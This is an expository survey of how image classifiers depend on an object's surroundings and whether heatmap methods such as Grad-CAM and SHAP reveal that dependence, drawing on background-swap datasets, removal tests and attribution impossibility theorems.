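In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan measured how much the features at an object's location depend on what is around it. Their test, the Keyhole Aperture Probe, comes from image search, where software often cuts an object out of its background to obtain a description of the object alone. It works like this:

1. Take a COCO photograph and the exact outline of one object in it.
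2. Paint everything outside the outline grey.
3. Run the network and average its features over the cells inside the outline. This average is the object's descriptor.
4. Find the most similar descriptor among about 845,000 objects from other, unedited photographs, and check whether it belongs to the same category.
5. Repeat with the full photograph, still averaging only over the cells inside the outline.

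The object's pixels and the cells that enter the average are the same with and without the grey paint. If the network's cells described only what lies beneath them, the paint would make no difference. Retention is the accuracy with the object alone divided by the accuracy with the full picture. The test used about 3,200 objects, 40 from each category. The last two columns of the table give retention for the smallest and largest thirds of the objects.

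| Network | Full picture | Object only | Retention | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 88.2% | 59.3% | 67% | 30% | 98% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 68.2% | 45.0% | 66% | 24% | 92% |
| DINOv3-L | 79.8% | 47.8% | 60% | 20% | 93% |
| ViT-L | 75.1% | 44.2% | 59% | 22% | 90% |
| MAE ViT-L | 24.1% | 13.7% | 57% | 33% | 72% |
| SigLIP2-512 | 85.8% | 47.1% | 55% | 20% | 88% |
| SigLIP2-L | 81.2% | 40.7% | 50% | 18% | 84% |
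| EVA-02-CLIP | 76.7% | 37.0% | 48% | 15% | 81% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 56.0% | 18.0% | 32% | 18% | 47% |
| EVA-02-MIM | 66.3% | 18.5% | 28% | 4% | 54% |

Every network lost about a third of its accuracy or more, even though the object was fully visible. The figure for MAE ViT-L means little because that network also did badly on full pictures. Average retention across the ten networks was 20% for small objects and 80% for large ones. A racket in a wide shot of a match would usually count as small, so its cells are probably among those that depend most on their surroundings.

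ConvNeXt-L, the only convolutional network in the table, lost about as much as the best transformer. In a comparison between networks of similar size with the same training data and resolution, the convolutional network retained 56.2% and the transformer 48.9%. Attention may make the mixing somewhat worse, but large receptive fields are enough to cause it.

These losses seem to conflict with Karjauv's finding that covering the surroundings hardly changed the labels of the cells over the object. Object size probably explains much of the difference, since objects in ImageNet tend to fill more of the picture than those in COCO. Karjauv also left everything inside the bounding box visible, which usually includes some background.

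### Whether the grey paint is to blame

Grey paint, like any filler, carries information, and the network's features respond to it. Meivar and Avidan examined the objects that DINOv2-G matched to the right category in the full picture but to the wrong one when the object was shown alone. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, to compare each object's descriptor with the average descriptor of its own category and with that of objects on plain backgrounds. Without the context, similarity to the object's own category fell from 0.65 to 0.29, while similarity to objects on plain backgrounds fell only from 0.40 to 0.31. About a third of the wrong matches were kites, which usually appear against a plain sky. The descriptor never included cells from the grey area, so the features in the cells over the object must have carried information about the plain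 background.

The researchers tried other background fills to check whether the result depended on using grey. Black barely changed the order of the ten networks (rank correlation 0.97). Blurring the background gave a correlation of 0.94, but DINOv2-G and DINOv3-L retained 9 to 12 points more than with grey. They had apparently still recognised the rough scene through the blur, because the gain disappeared when the researchers instead shuffled the background pixels, which keeps the colours but destroys the layout.

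In the most convincing check, the researchers pasted objects from another collection, INSTRE, into randomly chosen real scenes instead of using an artificial fill. All ten networks became less accurate, and for eight of them the loss was at least as large as with grey. Because real scenes aren't blank, blankness alone can't explain these losses, though the scenes may contain misleading evidence of their own.

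The linear classifiers that the researchers trained on these ten networks' features kept between 32% and 66% of their accuracy without the context, depending on the network. This is close to the range for image search.

A more serious objection is that the test matches an object without surroundings to objects with surroundings. The descriptor of a racket on grey might resemble those of other rackets on grey but differ from those of rackets on courts. The search would then fail because of this mismatch, even though the racket's own features were still there. The classifier results don't rule this out, because the researchers trained the classifiers on full pictures.

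Meivar and Avidan chose this design because search systems often compare a cut-out object with ordinary photographs. They say their figures don't show that a network is unable to represent an isolated object. Some of the loss appears to be avoidable. They trained small add-ons for three of the networks so that the description of a picture changed less as more of the context disappeared. Retention rose from 27.8% to 43.6% for EVA-02-MIM and by about four points for the other two, and accuracy on full pictures did not fall.

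The mismatch matters less for heatmaps than for judging what a network can represent. People draw heatmaps for classifiers that learned from full pictures, and the test shows that the features such a classifier would receive from the object's location change a great deal with the surroundings. But the retention figures can't separate useful evidence lost with the context from disturbance caused by the grey, so a retention of 60% doesn't show that 40% of the evidence at the object's location comes from context.

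### Swapping the background inside the network

A background can also continue to influence a network after the features at its location have been replaced. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested this by running a classifier on a picture and on a copy without one cue. For each layer separately, they replaced the first run's cells at the cue's location with those from the second run, then let the network finish its computation.

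They compute two numbers per layer. Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's own location:

locality = (sum of differences in cells at the cue's location) / (sum of differences in all cells)

Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect on the score that the swap undoes:

withdrawability = [S(original) − S(after the swap)] / [S(original) − S(copy without the cue)]

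Suppose the score is 10 for the original and 4 for the copy. If a swap at an early layer lowers the score to 4.6, withdrawability is (10 − 4.6) / (10 − 4) = 0.9. If the same swap at a late layer lowers it only to 9.4, withdrawability is 0.1, and most of the cue's effect reaches the score through other cells. The researchers call it lock-in when withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive tested layers.

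The experiments used two collections with planted shortcuts. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and in 95% of the training pictures the background matches the type of bird. UrbanCars contains pictures of urban and country cars, each with a background and a second object that usually match the car. The researchers removed a background by replacing it with one of the opposite type. They kept only cases where removing the cue lowered the class score by at least 0.5, so the percentages below don't measure how often the classifiers relied on context.

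| Collection | Network | Locality fell before lock-in | Cases with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

Depth runs from 0 at the first tested layer to 1 at the last. In most cases, the cue's effect had largely moved away from the cue's own cells about three fifths of the way through the network.

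According to the paper's subtitle, classifiers keep using cues after the cues are removed. This happens only when a cue is removed inside the network, after other cells have picked up information about it. Removing the cue from the picture itself eliminates its effect by definition.

To check that lock-in matters for repairing a classifier, Wang and Lu trained a small module that rebuilds the cells at the cue's location as they would look without the cue. They then compared the best layer before lock-in with the best layer after it, measuring accuracy on the hardest combination of class and shortcut. For the ResNet-50, accuracy was 94.1% before lock-in and 86.7% after it on Waterbirds, and 77.5% and 71.4% on UrbanCars. They used the correct answers to pick the best layers, so these figures are not realistic estimates of how well a repair would work. The comparison still supports their account,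 because they picked both layers this way.

The transformer results are weaker evidence about the object's cells than the ResNet results are. A ViT-B/16 normally computes its answer from a class token, an extra token with no location in the picture that collects information from all the patches. The researchers never swapped this token. In the last layer, swapping the patches can't change the answer, so withdrawability must end at zero even if no information ever moved from the background to the bird.

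Enlarging the swapped region delayed lock-in, as one would expect if the cue's information spreads to nearby cells first, but lock-in remained common. The choice of replacement background mattered less. Drawing it from all backgrounds instead of only the opposite type kept the order in which pictures locked in similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79 over 2,312 pictures.

### From cells to Grad-CAM

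Neither preprint tests heatmaps. Wang and Lu say that a map may still highlight a cue after the cue's location has stopped controlling the answer, but they don't draw any maps to check. The claim that Grad-CAM places evidence from the context on the object is an inference from how these networks compute their scores.

The inference is fairly direct for the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds because, apart from a constant, the network's score is the sum of the contributions of the cells in its last layer, and Grad-CAM displays those contributions. A swap at that layer changes only the contributions of the background cells. Withdrawability there is therefore the share of the background's effect that passes through background cells, and the rest passes through the cells over the bird. Suppose the water adds 6 points to the score for "waterbird" and withdrawability at the last layer is 0.2. Then 1.2 of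 those points come from cells over the water and 4.8 come from cells over the bird, so somebody who saw the map would credit the 4.8 points to the bird.

Lock-in requires low withdrawability for three layers in a row, which need not include the last one, so this calculation applies only where withdrawability stays low through the last layer. The result is also surprising, which is a reason to replicate it. Wang and Lu count a cell as background if at least a quarter of it shows background. On the final grid of a ResNet-50, which has only 7 by 7 cells, this leaves few cells for the bird. Those few would have to carry most of the effect of a change that appears directly in all the others. This is possible if the network has learned to combine bird and background in the same features.

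Meivar and Avidan show that the features at an object's location change with its surroundings, but a class score might depend mainly on the parts of those features that stay the same. The large drop in their linear classifiers' accuracy makes this unlikely for COCO's categories. We still don't know how much of the heat on an object in a typical Grad-CAM map comes from its context.

### Heatmaps that go back to the pixels

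Some methods avoid the step from cells to blocks by tracing the score back to the pixels. In the two-cell example, the derivative of the score is 1 for the racket evidence and 4 for the person evidence, so even a plain gradient map would put more heat on the person. But that map would fail if the person's effect had reached a ceiling, as in the earlier tennis racket formula.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works back to the pixels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) extends it to show which pixels produced the activity in a single feature map. The paper recommends this over enlarging the feature map, since receptive fields in late layers can cover the whole image. But the maps that marked a watermark the classifier had no reason to use suggest that propagation can itself create false heat.

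Zhang and Günther turned their test for single cells into a heatmap method by changing the picture to lower the class score instead. They compared it with other methods on five ImageNet photographs from each class. When they removed the 10% of pixels that each map ranked highest, their maps scored 0.425 on a measure of how quickly the network's performance fell, against 0.267 for Grad-CAM. When they removed 50%, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, with 2.256 against 2.167. The new maps are therefore better at finding the most important pixels, but not at ranking half of the picture.

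This method needs much more computation than Grad-CAM. It takes 500 gradient steps per picture by default, while Grad-CAM needs one backward pass, although they report that using fewer, larger steps changes the maps little. The raw maps are also speckled, so they blur them, and how much to blur is a matter of judgement. With too much blur, the map highlights nearly all of a face. They haven't yet tried the method on transformers, where mixing can happen within a single layer.

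Finer maps also tend to score lower on the overlap between the highlighted area and the object's outline, a measure that many comparisons use. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), a method that works back through the network's derivatives beat the Grad-CAM family on tests that remove or restore the highest-ranked pixels. Score-CAM, one of that family, still had the best overlap, because its smooth maps cover whole objects while the finer maps mark edges and small parts.

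Overlap with the object is a poor measure for detecting context reliance, because a map that correctly marked the person as evidence for the racket would score lower for it. In one of Zhang and Günther's examples, a variant of Grad-CAM spreads heat onto the grass around a bird, while their own maps stay on the bird. Their maps are an improvement only if the network ignored the grass, and testing that would require a copy of the photograph with the grass replaced.

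## Swapped and blanked backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Comparing heatmaps with context reliance takes thousands of images whose backgrounds have been replaced. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made them in *Noise or Signal*, for a collection called ImageNet-9. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Another group later produced heatmaps for the same images, so we can check whether the heat on the background changes when the classifier's answers do.

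### One object on several backgrounds

ImageNet-9 has 450 test pictures per class. Xiao and colleagues traced the objects with a program called GrabCut and removed badly traced test pictures by hand. These are the main versions of each picture:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another picture of the same class |
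| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a picture of the next class on the list |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with a repeated strip of background | Unchanged |

They measure dependence on the background with

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Pasted objects can have rough edges and traces of their old background. Both versions have these flaws, so the gap isolates the effect of the new background's class. Wang and Lu use the two versions as matched pairs in their experiments, with Only-FG as a second reference.

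A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original images correctly, compared with 82.3% of Mixed-Same images, which have backgrounds from the same class, and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand images, which have backgrounds from random classes. Accuracy fell 19.9 points between the original images and Mixed-Rand, but only 6.0 points between the Mixed-Same control and Mixed-Rand. That 6.0-point gap may miss some context reliance, because Mixed-Same can also change the context. For example, it could move a fish from a market stall to a coral reef, since both count as fish backgrounds.

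The gap was 6.0 to 13.6 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 12.6 to 22.0 points for five trained only on the nine classes. Training with finer classes reduced the gap by 2.3 points, and training on more pictures hardly reduced it, so most of the difference between the two groups remains unexplained.

For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead. This figure takes the worst case from many backgrounds, and even the most misleading insect background had this effect on only 52% of the other objects. Xiao and colleagues also estimate that classifiers need the background for about 35% of pictures, based on those classified correctly in the original but incorrectly in the Mixed-Rand copy. This estimate is probably too high, since a random background can mislead a classifier and the pasting itself causes some errors.

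Newer networks still have a gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand accuracy. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tested three encoders trained on captioned pictures. They lost 6.0 to 7.0 points on Mixed-Same and 17.2 to 18.7 on Mixed-Rand, for gaps of 11.1 to 12.1 points. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), DINOv2 models had larger gaps than ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own model, which uses learned masks to separate the object from its background, had the smallest gap, 2.4 points. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition gets steadily worse as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object.

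### Accuracy falls while the heat stays put

Adhikari and Mopuri (2024), in *Lost in Context*, drew heatmaps for 3,602 ImageNet-9 pictures and their edited copies, using Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, guided backpropagation and FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers. They kept only pictures in which the background covers more than 30% of the area. For each map they computed the context share:

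context share = (sum of heat outside the object's outline) / (sum of heat in the whole picture)

The table shows the networks' accuracy. "Average fall" is their accuracy on the original pictures minus their mean accuracy on the four edited versions, and the last column is the background gap.

| Network | Original | Black | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Average fall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
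| ResNet-101 | 96.9% | 91.0% | 91.4% | 86.1% | 84.8% | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 88.1% | 89.6% | 83.8% | 82.1% | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| ViT (base) | 96.5% | 84.9% | 89.3% | 83.7% | 82.5% | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on nine classes | 95.8% | 84.5% | 90.7% | 76.2% | 72.2% | 14.9 | 14.5 |
| EfficientNet | 95.4% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 76.8% | 74.1% | 15.0 | 9.4 |

Accuracy fell by 8.6 to 15.0 points on average, but the context share stayed nearly the same across the versions. Even on a black background, more than 30% of the heat lay outside the object. Filling the background with noise or a plain average colour instead of black made little difference. Adhikari and Mopuri conclude that the maps assign importance to context regardless of what it contains.

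The context share did not fall sharply when the context was removed, as it should have if it measured context reliance. It evidently measures something else, though the maps may still depend partly on the context.

Part of the disagreement comes from the accuracy figures. EfficientNet lost 9.2 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still belongs to the right class, so its average fall of 15.0 points overstates its reliance on class-related context. Odd-looking backgrounds alone don't seem to explain the losses, since adding fog, snow, blur, noise or large pixels to the background lowered the five networks' accuracy by only 2.2 to 5.4 points on average, although those pictures had no pasted objects. The gaps of 5.3 to 14.5 points are safer evidence, and they are still too large to dismiss.

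The average context share would also barely change if the heat shifted only in the pictures where the answer changed. Adhikari and Mopuri report that the context share was about 20% higher in misclassified pictures. The ResNet-50 misclassified 4.1% of the originals and 17.9% of the Mixed-Next copies. If "20% higher" means 20 percentage points, the extra errors would raise the average share by less than 3 points.

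The higher share in misclassified pictures may even be correct, because the maps explain whichever class the network ranked first. If a dog on a reef gets the label "fish", the map shows the evidence for "fish", and much of that may well lie on the reef. The study doesn't report whether a high share on the original picture predicts that swapping the background will change the network's answer, which is what a user would want to know.

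### What a share leaves out

A share also hides how much heat there is. Suppose that a map is exact and its values add up to the score for "dog":

| Version | Heat on dog | Heat on background | Score for "dog" | Context share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 3 | 9 | 33% |
| Swapped background | 4 | 2 | 6 | 33% |

Swapping the background lowers the score by a third, and the classifier's answer changes if another class scores 7. The share of heat on the dog stays the same because the heat there fell in proportion to the score. This can happen in a real network because the features at the object's location partly depend on the surroundings.

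Coarse maps can also put heat outside the outline without marking the background as important. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell of a ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid is 32 pixels wide. A centred square object half as wide as the picture overlaps a 5 by 5 block of cells. If all 25 cells are equally hot, 51% of the heat falls outside the object. Real maps are usually hotter in the middle, but this spillover could easily account for much of the 30% on a black background. It can't explain heat far from the object, or heat in pixel-level maps such as those from guided backpropagation.

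Karjauv's results suggest that background cells in transformers can carry information about the object, so heat on the background may reflect evidence from the object. A black background isn't neutral, since it lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.6 points in the table above.

The object's size also affects how to interpret its context share. Adhikari and Mopuri found similar context shares for objects that cover less than 20% of the picture and for those that cover 30% to 50%, and they conclude that size has little effect on how a network uses context. But two maps with the same share can be very different. If the share is 35%, each pixel of an object that covers 40% of the picture gets about 3 times as much heat as a background pixel. For an object that covers 10%, each pixel gets about 17 times as much.

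Other tests, including Meivar and Avidan's, find that object size has an effect. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that shrinking the object nearly doubled the rate of background-driven errors in CLIP-type models, compared with varying only the background.

### A map that only marks the centre

Objects in ImageNet are often near the centre, so a heatmap that is only a central blob, the same for every picture, would put much of its heat on the object. Its context share would also stay the same when the background changed, because the object doesn't move. A map can therefore have a stable, fairly low context share without depending on the classifier. *Lost in Context* doesn't compare its maps with such a blob.

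*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) did include this baseline, the centre blob. They tested heatmaps from a network that detects AI-generated pictures, using 368 photographs in which an AI tool had altered one region. Their best map was no better than the blob at ranking pixels in the altered region above the others.

The blob did much worse on a test that deletes the highlighted regions and measures how much the network's output changes. It never beat a random map, and it was worse than random on fully generated pictures. Twelve of the seventeen maps tested beat random on the altered photographs, and eight did on the generated ones. Detecting AI pictures is a different task from recognising objects, but in both, a map can mark the right region without reflecting what changes the network's output.

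### Noise on the object or on the background

The average shares in *Lost in Context* don't show whether heatmaps can at least identify which of several networks relies more on the background. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared many networks on RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes with outlines of the objects. They added random noise either to the object or to the background and computed

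relative foreground sensitivity = (B − F) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a))

B is the accuracy with a noisy background, F is the accuracy with a noisy object, and a is their average. The denominator is the largest difference possible with that average, so the result lies between −1 and 1. A network with 80% for B and 60% for F scores 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33. A network with 95% and 75% has the same 20-point difference but scores 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67, because the largest difference possible with its average is smaller.

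This isn't quite a removal test, because noise only makes a region harder to read. The researchers repeated it with noise adjusted for the size of the region and got similar results. ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small edits designed to fool a network, had the lowest sensitivity to the object relative to the background. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the background was grey. Both results suggest that these networks rely more on the background than most of the others do.

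The Grad-CAM maps didn't reveal these differences. The researchers marked every pixel with at least half of the maximum heat and measured the overlap with the object's outline. The average overlap was similar across networks, despite large differences in the noise test. This is stronger evidence than the constant context share against judging reliance by where the heat falls, because it compares networks whose behaviour clearly differed. But overlap is a crude summary of a map because it ignores everything below half of the maximum. Centred objects also probably make the overlaps more alike.

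The maps were more useful for finding particular cues. When the researchers ranked the pictures by how much more heat lay on the object than on the background, the lowest-ranked ones showed water around ships, and twigs and feeders around birds. The noise test independently showed that many networks were more sensitive to the background than to the object in pictures of ships.

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi's later dataset, *Hard ImageNet*, has 15 classes with strong misleading cues, and its objects are smaller and less centred than those in RIVAL10. Networks appeared to rely on such cues far more in these images, according to measures based on noise, heatmaps and removal. Heatmaps can apparently reflect a large difference in reliance between datasets, though smaller objects would lower the heatmaps' overlap with the object outline even if reliance were the same.

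The two ResNet-50s in *Lost in Context* also differ in the expected direction. The network trained on nine classes had a gap of 14.5 points and a Score-CAM context share above 60%, while the network trained on ImageNet had a gap of 5.8 points and a share below 40%. However, the nine-class network's share stayed above 60% in every version, so it seems to depend on the network rather than on the background shown.

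Training a network to produce different heatmaps can also change how it classifies images. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf fine-tuned vision transformers on a small number of images with outlined objects, rewarding maps with less heat on the background. As the title indicates, the networks became more robust, which would be surprising if the maps were unrelated to the networks' use of the background. But once a network has been trained to produce clean maps, a clean map is no longer independent evidence that the network ignores the background.

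### Labels from small patches of background

One can also test for context reliance without a heatmap by giving the classifier only the background. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-9 backgrounds without objects, and these networks classified around 40% to 50% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy comes from the shape of the blanked area. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the backgrounds, apparently because the blanked area reveals the object's size.

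Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, instead trained four convolutional networks on whole pictures from eight plant and farming collections, then tested them on small patches. They cut a square of 20 by 20 pixels from each corner and from the centre, and enlarged it to the size that the network expects. A follow-up, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* by Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), lists the ranges of accuracy:

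| Collection | Classes | Guessing | Accuracy on patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50% | 85.6–92.4% |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1% | 51.3–55.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50% | 58.4–80.6% |
| Cassava | 5 | 20% | 16.0–55.8% |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 9.1% | 11.4–22.8% |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 6.7% | 9.1–19.1% |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 3.7% | 2.0–7.1% |
| Oxford 102 Flower | 102 | 0.98% | 0.6–3.9% |

Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues report above-chance accuracy on six of the eight collections, and substantially above chance on four. But "chance" here means choosing every class equally often. If half of the pictures belong to one class, a network that always names that class gets 50% right without using the patch. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the top four collections with equal numbers of pictures per class. Unequal class sizes explained a substantial part of the result for some collections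 and networks, while for others the accuracy stayed above chance.

The centre patch may also contain part of the plant, and some of the background may be legitimate context. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) proposes shuffling image tiles and applying filters to tell such context apart from background noise.

Experiments with PlantVillage suggest that a background can contain more information than a classifier uses. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (2022) describes a model trained on just eight background pixels per picture, which reached 49.0% accuracy, against 2.6% for guessing. In a separate study, networks trained on whole PlantVillage pictures got at most 19.1% from a patch of 400 pixels. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different numbers of classes and an enlarged patch looks unlike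 anything in training. But a network trained on pictures of whole leaves may have little need to learn all the information in the background.

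## How to build a test that separates the two

A network that correctly labels small patches of background can get its answer from the background, but this doesn't show whether it needs the background when the object is visible. Separating object reliance from context reliance requires the network's scores on four versions of a photograph: with both object and background, with only the object, with only the background, and with neither. Heatmap methods often reduce these scores to one number for the object and one for the background, which can make two very different classifiers look the same.

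### Two models with the same Shapley values

Suppose that two classifiers give these probabilities for "tennis racket":

| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Object only | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| Context only | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A common way to divide a score among cues is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and which SHAP estimates. One starts with the empty version, adds the cues one at a time, and notes how much each raises the score. The amount can depend on the order, so one averages over both orders:

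object's share = ½ · [S(object only) − S(neither)] + ½ · [S(both) − S(context only)]

The racket's share is ½ · 0.25 + ½ · 0.80 = 0.525 for model A and ½ · 0.525 + ½ · 0.525 = 0.525 for model B. The context's share is 0.325 in both models. An exact SHAP map with one patch for the racket and one for its context would therefore be the same for both models.

Without the context, however, model A falls to 0.30 and model B only to 0.575. If they report a racket whenever the probability is above 0.5, model A misses the racket and model B still finds it. The two models differ in their interaction, the part of the score that appears only when object and context are present together:

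interaction = S(both) − S(object only) − S(context only) + S(neither)

The interaction between the two cues is 0.55 for model A and 0 for model B. In model B, each cue adds the same amount whether or not the other is there. In model A, most of the rise from 0.05 to 0.90 needs both cues, and the Shapley value gives each cue half of the interaction, 0.275.

The interaction can also be negative. Among the four imaginary classifiers at the beginning, it is 6 for the one that needs racket and person together and −8 for the one that can use either. Each cue has a Shapley value of 5 in both classifiers, so Shapley values can't distinguish a classifier that needs both cues from one that needs only one of them.

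Leaving out the empty version causes a similar problem. Suppose a classifier scores 0.90 with both cues and 0.50 with either one alone. If the empty version scores 0.10, each cue adds 0.40 whether or not the other is present. If the empty version scores 0.50, neither cue raises the score by itself, and the entire 0.40 gain comes from their interaction.

The interaction also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), it is 2.30 for model A and −0.54 for model B. Model A's interaction is large on either scale, but model B's is zero only on the probability scale, so one should choose the scale in advance and not read much into small interactions.

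### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The two models show that one set of Shapley values can hide a difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result about what users can infer from such values. It holds under four conditions:

- *Completeness:* the values for all features add up to the model's output for the image minus its average output for some baseline, such as a black image.
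- *Linearity:* if the model merely adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value that it would get from its own function alone.
- *A distant baseline:* the features vary continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- *A rich class of models:* the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and consist of a few linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

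SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose that a user looks at the value for one feature and decides whether changing that feature within the range would affect the output. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding no effect. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. The theorem is that

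specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin without looking at the heatmap gives 0.5 for both, so no rule for reading the heatmap can guarantee better results than guessing.

Suppose two models each have a single feature, the opacity of a watermark, and the baseline is an opacity of 0. In the first model, the score rises from 0 to 1 as the opacity goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays at 1. In the second, the score stays at 0 until the opacity reaches 0.5 and then rises to 1 at full opacity. For a fully opaque watermark, completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both models, but making the watermark slightly fainter lowers the score only in the second.

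The theorem concerns small changes to the original picture, while a removal test takes the cue away completely. In the watermark example, full removal lowers the score by 1 in both models, which matches the heatmap. But when two cues interact, as in models A and B, the heatmap can be wrong about full removal too. Without further evidence, there is little reason to trust a complete and linear heatmap about either small changes or full removal.

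The guarantee also fails only in the worst case, and the networks people train might be easier to interpret. But Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived models. They show that for a very simple family of random models, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's local response at least a quarter of the time. They also tested convolutional networks on three datasets of small images. SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient maps, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance at identifying the pixels whose values mattered most. These tests changed one pixel at a time, usually by up to 10% of its range, whereas a person in a photograph covers thousands of pixels, so the result is only indirect evidence about context.

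The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects the effect of a sufficiently small change. But removing a person is a large change, and the gradient can miss its effect, as the earlier tennis racket formula shows.

Their alternative is to run the model many times on altered inputs. If the output can't jump abruptly, an effect of a certain size must cover more than a tiny part of the input range, so random trials will eventually find it. When each trial has a 10% chance of exposing the effect, 22 trials find it with a probability of about 90%. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten watermark pixels, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity. A removal test needs far fewer because it examines only one change,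 the disappearance of a named cue, but its result applies only to that change.

### What takes the place of the missing cue

A convolutional network can't process an image with missing pixels, so a removal test has to replace the removed pixels with something. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that the replacement can change the prediction more than the loss of the original content does, an effect they call missingness bias. When they blacked out half of each ImageNet photograph in squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a ResNet-50 more often predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because of the pattern of squares.

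The classifier's answers changed quickly even when the researchers started by removing the squares that a heatmap had ranked lowest. This is close to a sham edit, which should have no effect because it removes nothing important, but the low-ranked squares may have mattered more than the heatmap suggested.

Missingness bias also affects heatmaps that work by hiding patches. Jain and colleagues drew LIME maps for the ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. The top-ranked patches for any two colours agreed barely more than randomly chosen patches would. Blacking out LIME's top patches changed the network's predictions about as fast as blacking out random ones.

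Vision transformers don't need the fill, because they can run on an incomplete set of tokens. When the researchers dropped the tokens for the hidden squares, a transformer mostly kept its original answer or chose a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends the same approach. Dropping tokens reduces the bias but may not remove every trace of the missing object. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the network could still use the shape of a racket-shaped gap.

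Retraining convolutional networks with half of the squares missing reduced the bias. But the retrained network is different from the one to be tested, and it may have learned to use context differently.

The bias complicates the racket result, which came from testing a ResNet with grey boxes. Jain and colleagues removed people from 21,634 COCO photographs and compared the other objects that two networks reported before and after the removal. The list changed more for a ResNet-50 with the people blacked out than for a transformer with the tokens covering them dropped. The difference may come partly from missingness bias and partly from the ResNet's stronger reliance on people. The comparison can't separate these explanations because both the network and the removal method differ.

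Fills can also leave part of the cue in the image. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) filled the outlines of birds in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and checked how often an Inception network still named the correct species.

| Bird replaced with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
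| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The network evidently still classifies a blurred bird as a bird about a quarter of the time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* suggests both blurring and inpainting to remove information, but these figures support only inpainting.

A lower percentage of correct answers doesn't always mean the bird was removed more completely. A network that recognises a duck partly by the pond should sometimes still answer correctly when the duck is completely gone. Noise left the fewest correct answers, but a bird-shaped patch of noise may itself mislead the network, so the table doesn't show whether noise or inpainting removed the birds more completely.

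Agarwal and Nguyen also slid a 53-by-53-pixel square across 1,000 photographs. When the square lay outside the object's bounding box, the probability of the correct class changed by an average of 0.09 if the square was filled with grey and 0.04 if it was inpainted. They attribute the difference to the grey being unrealistic. That is probably part of the reason, but an inpainter that replaces grass with more grass leaves the context in place, so we would expect a smaller change even from a network that uses the grass.

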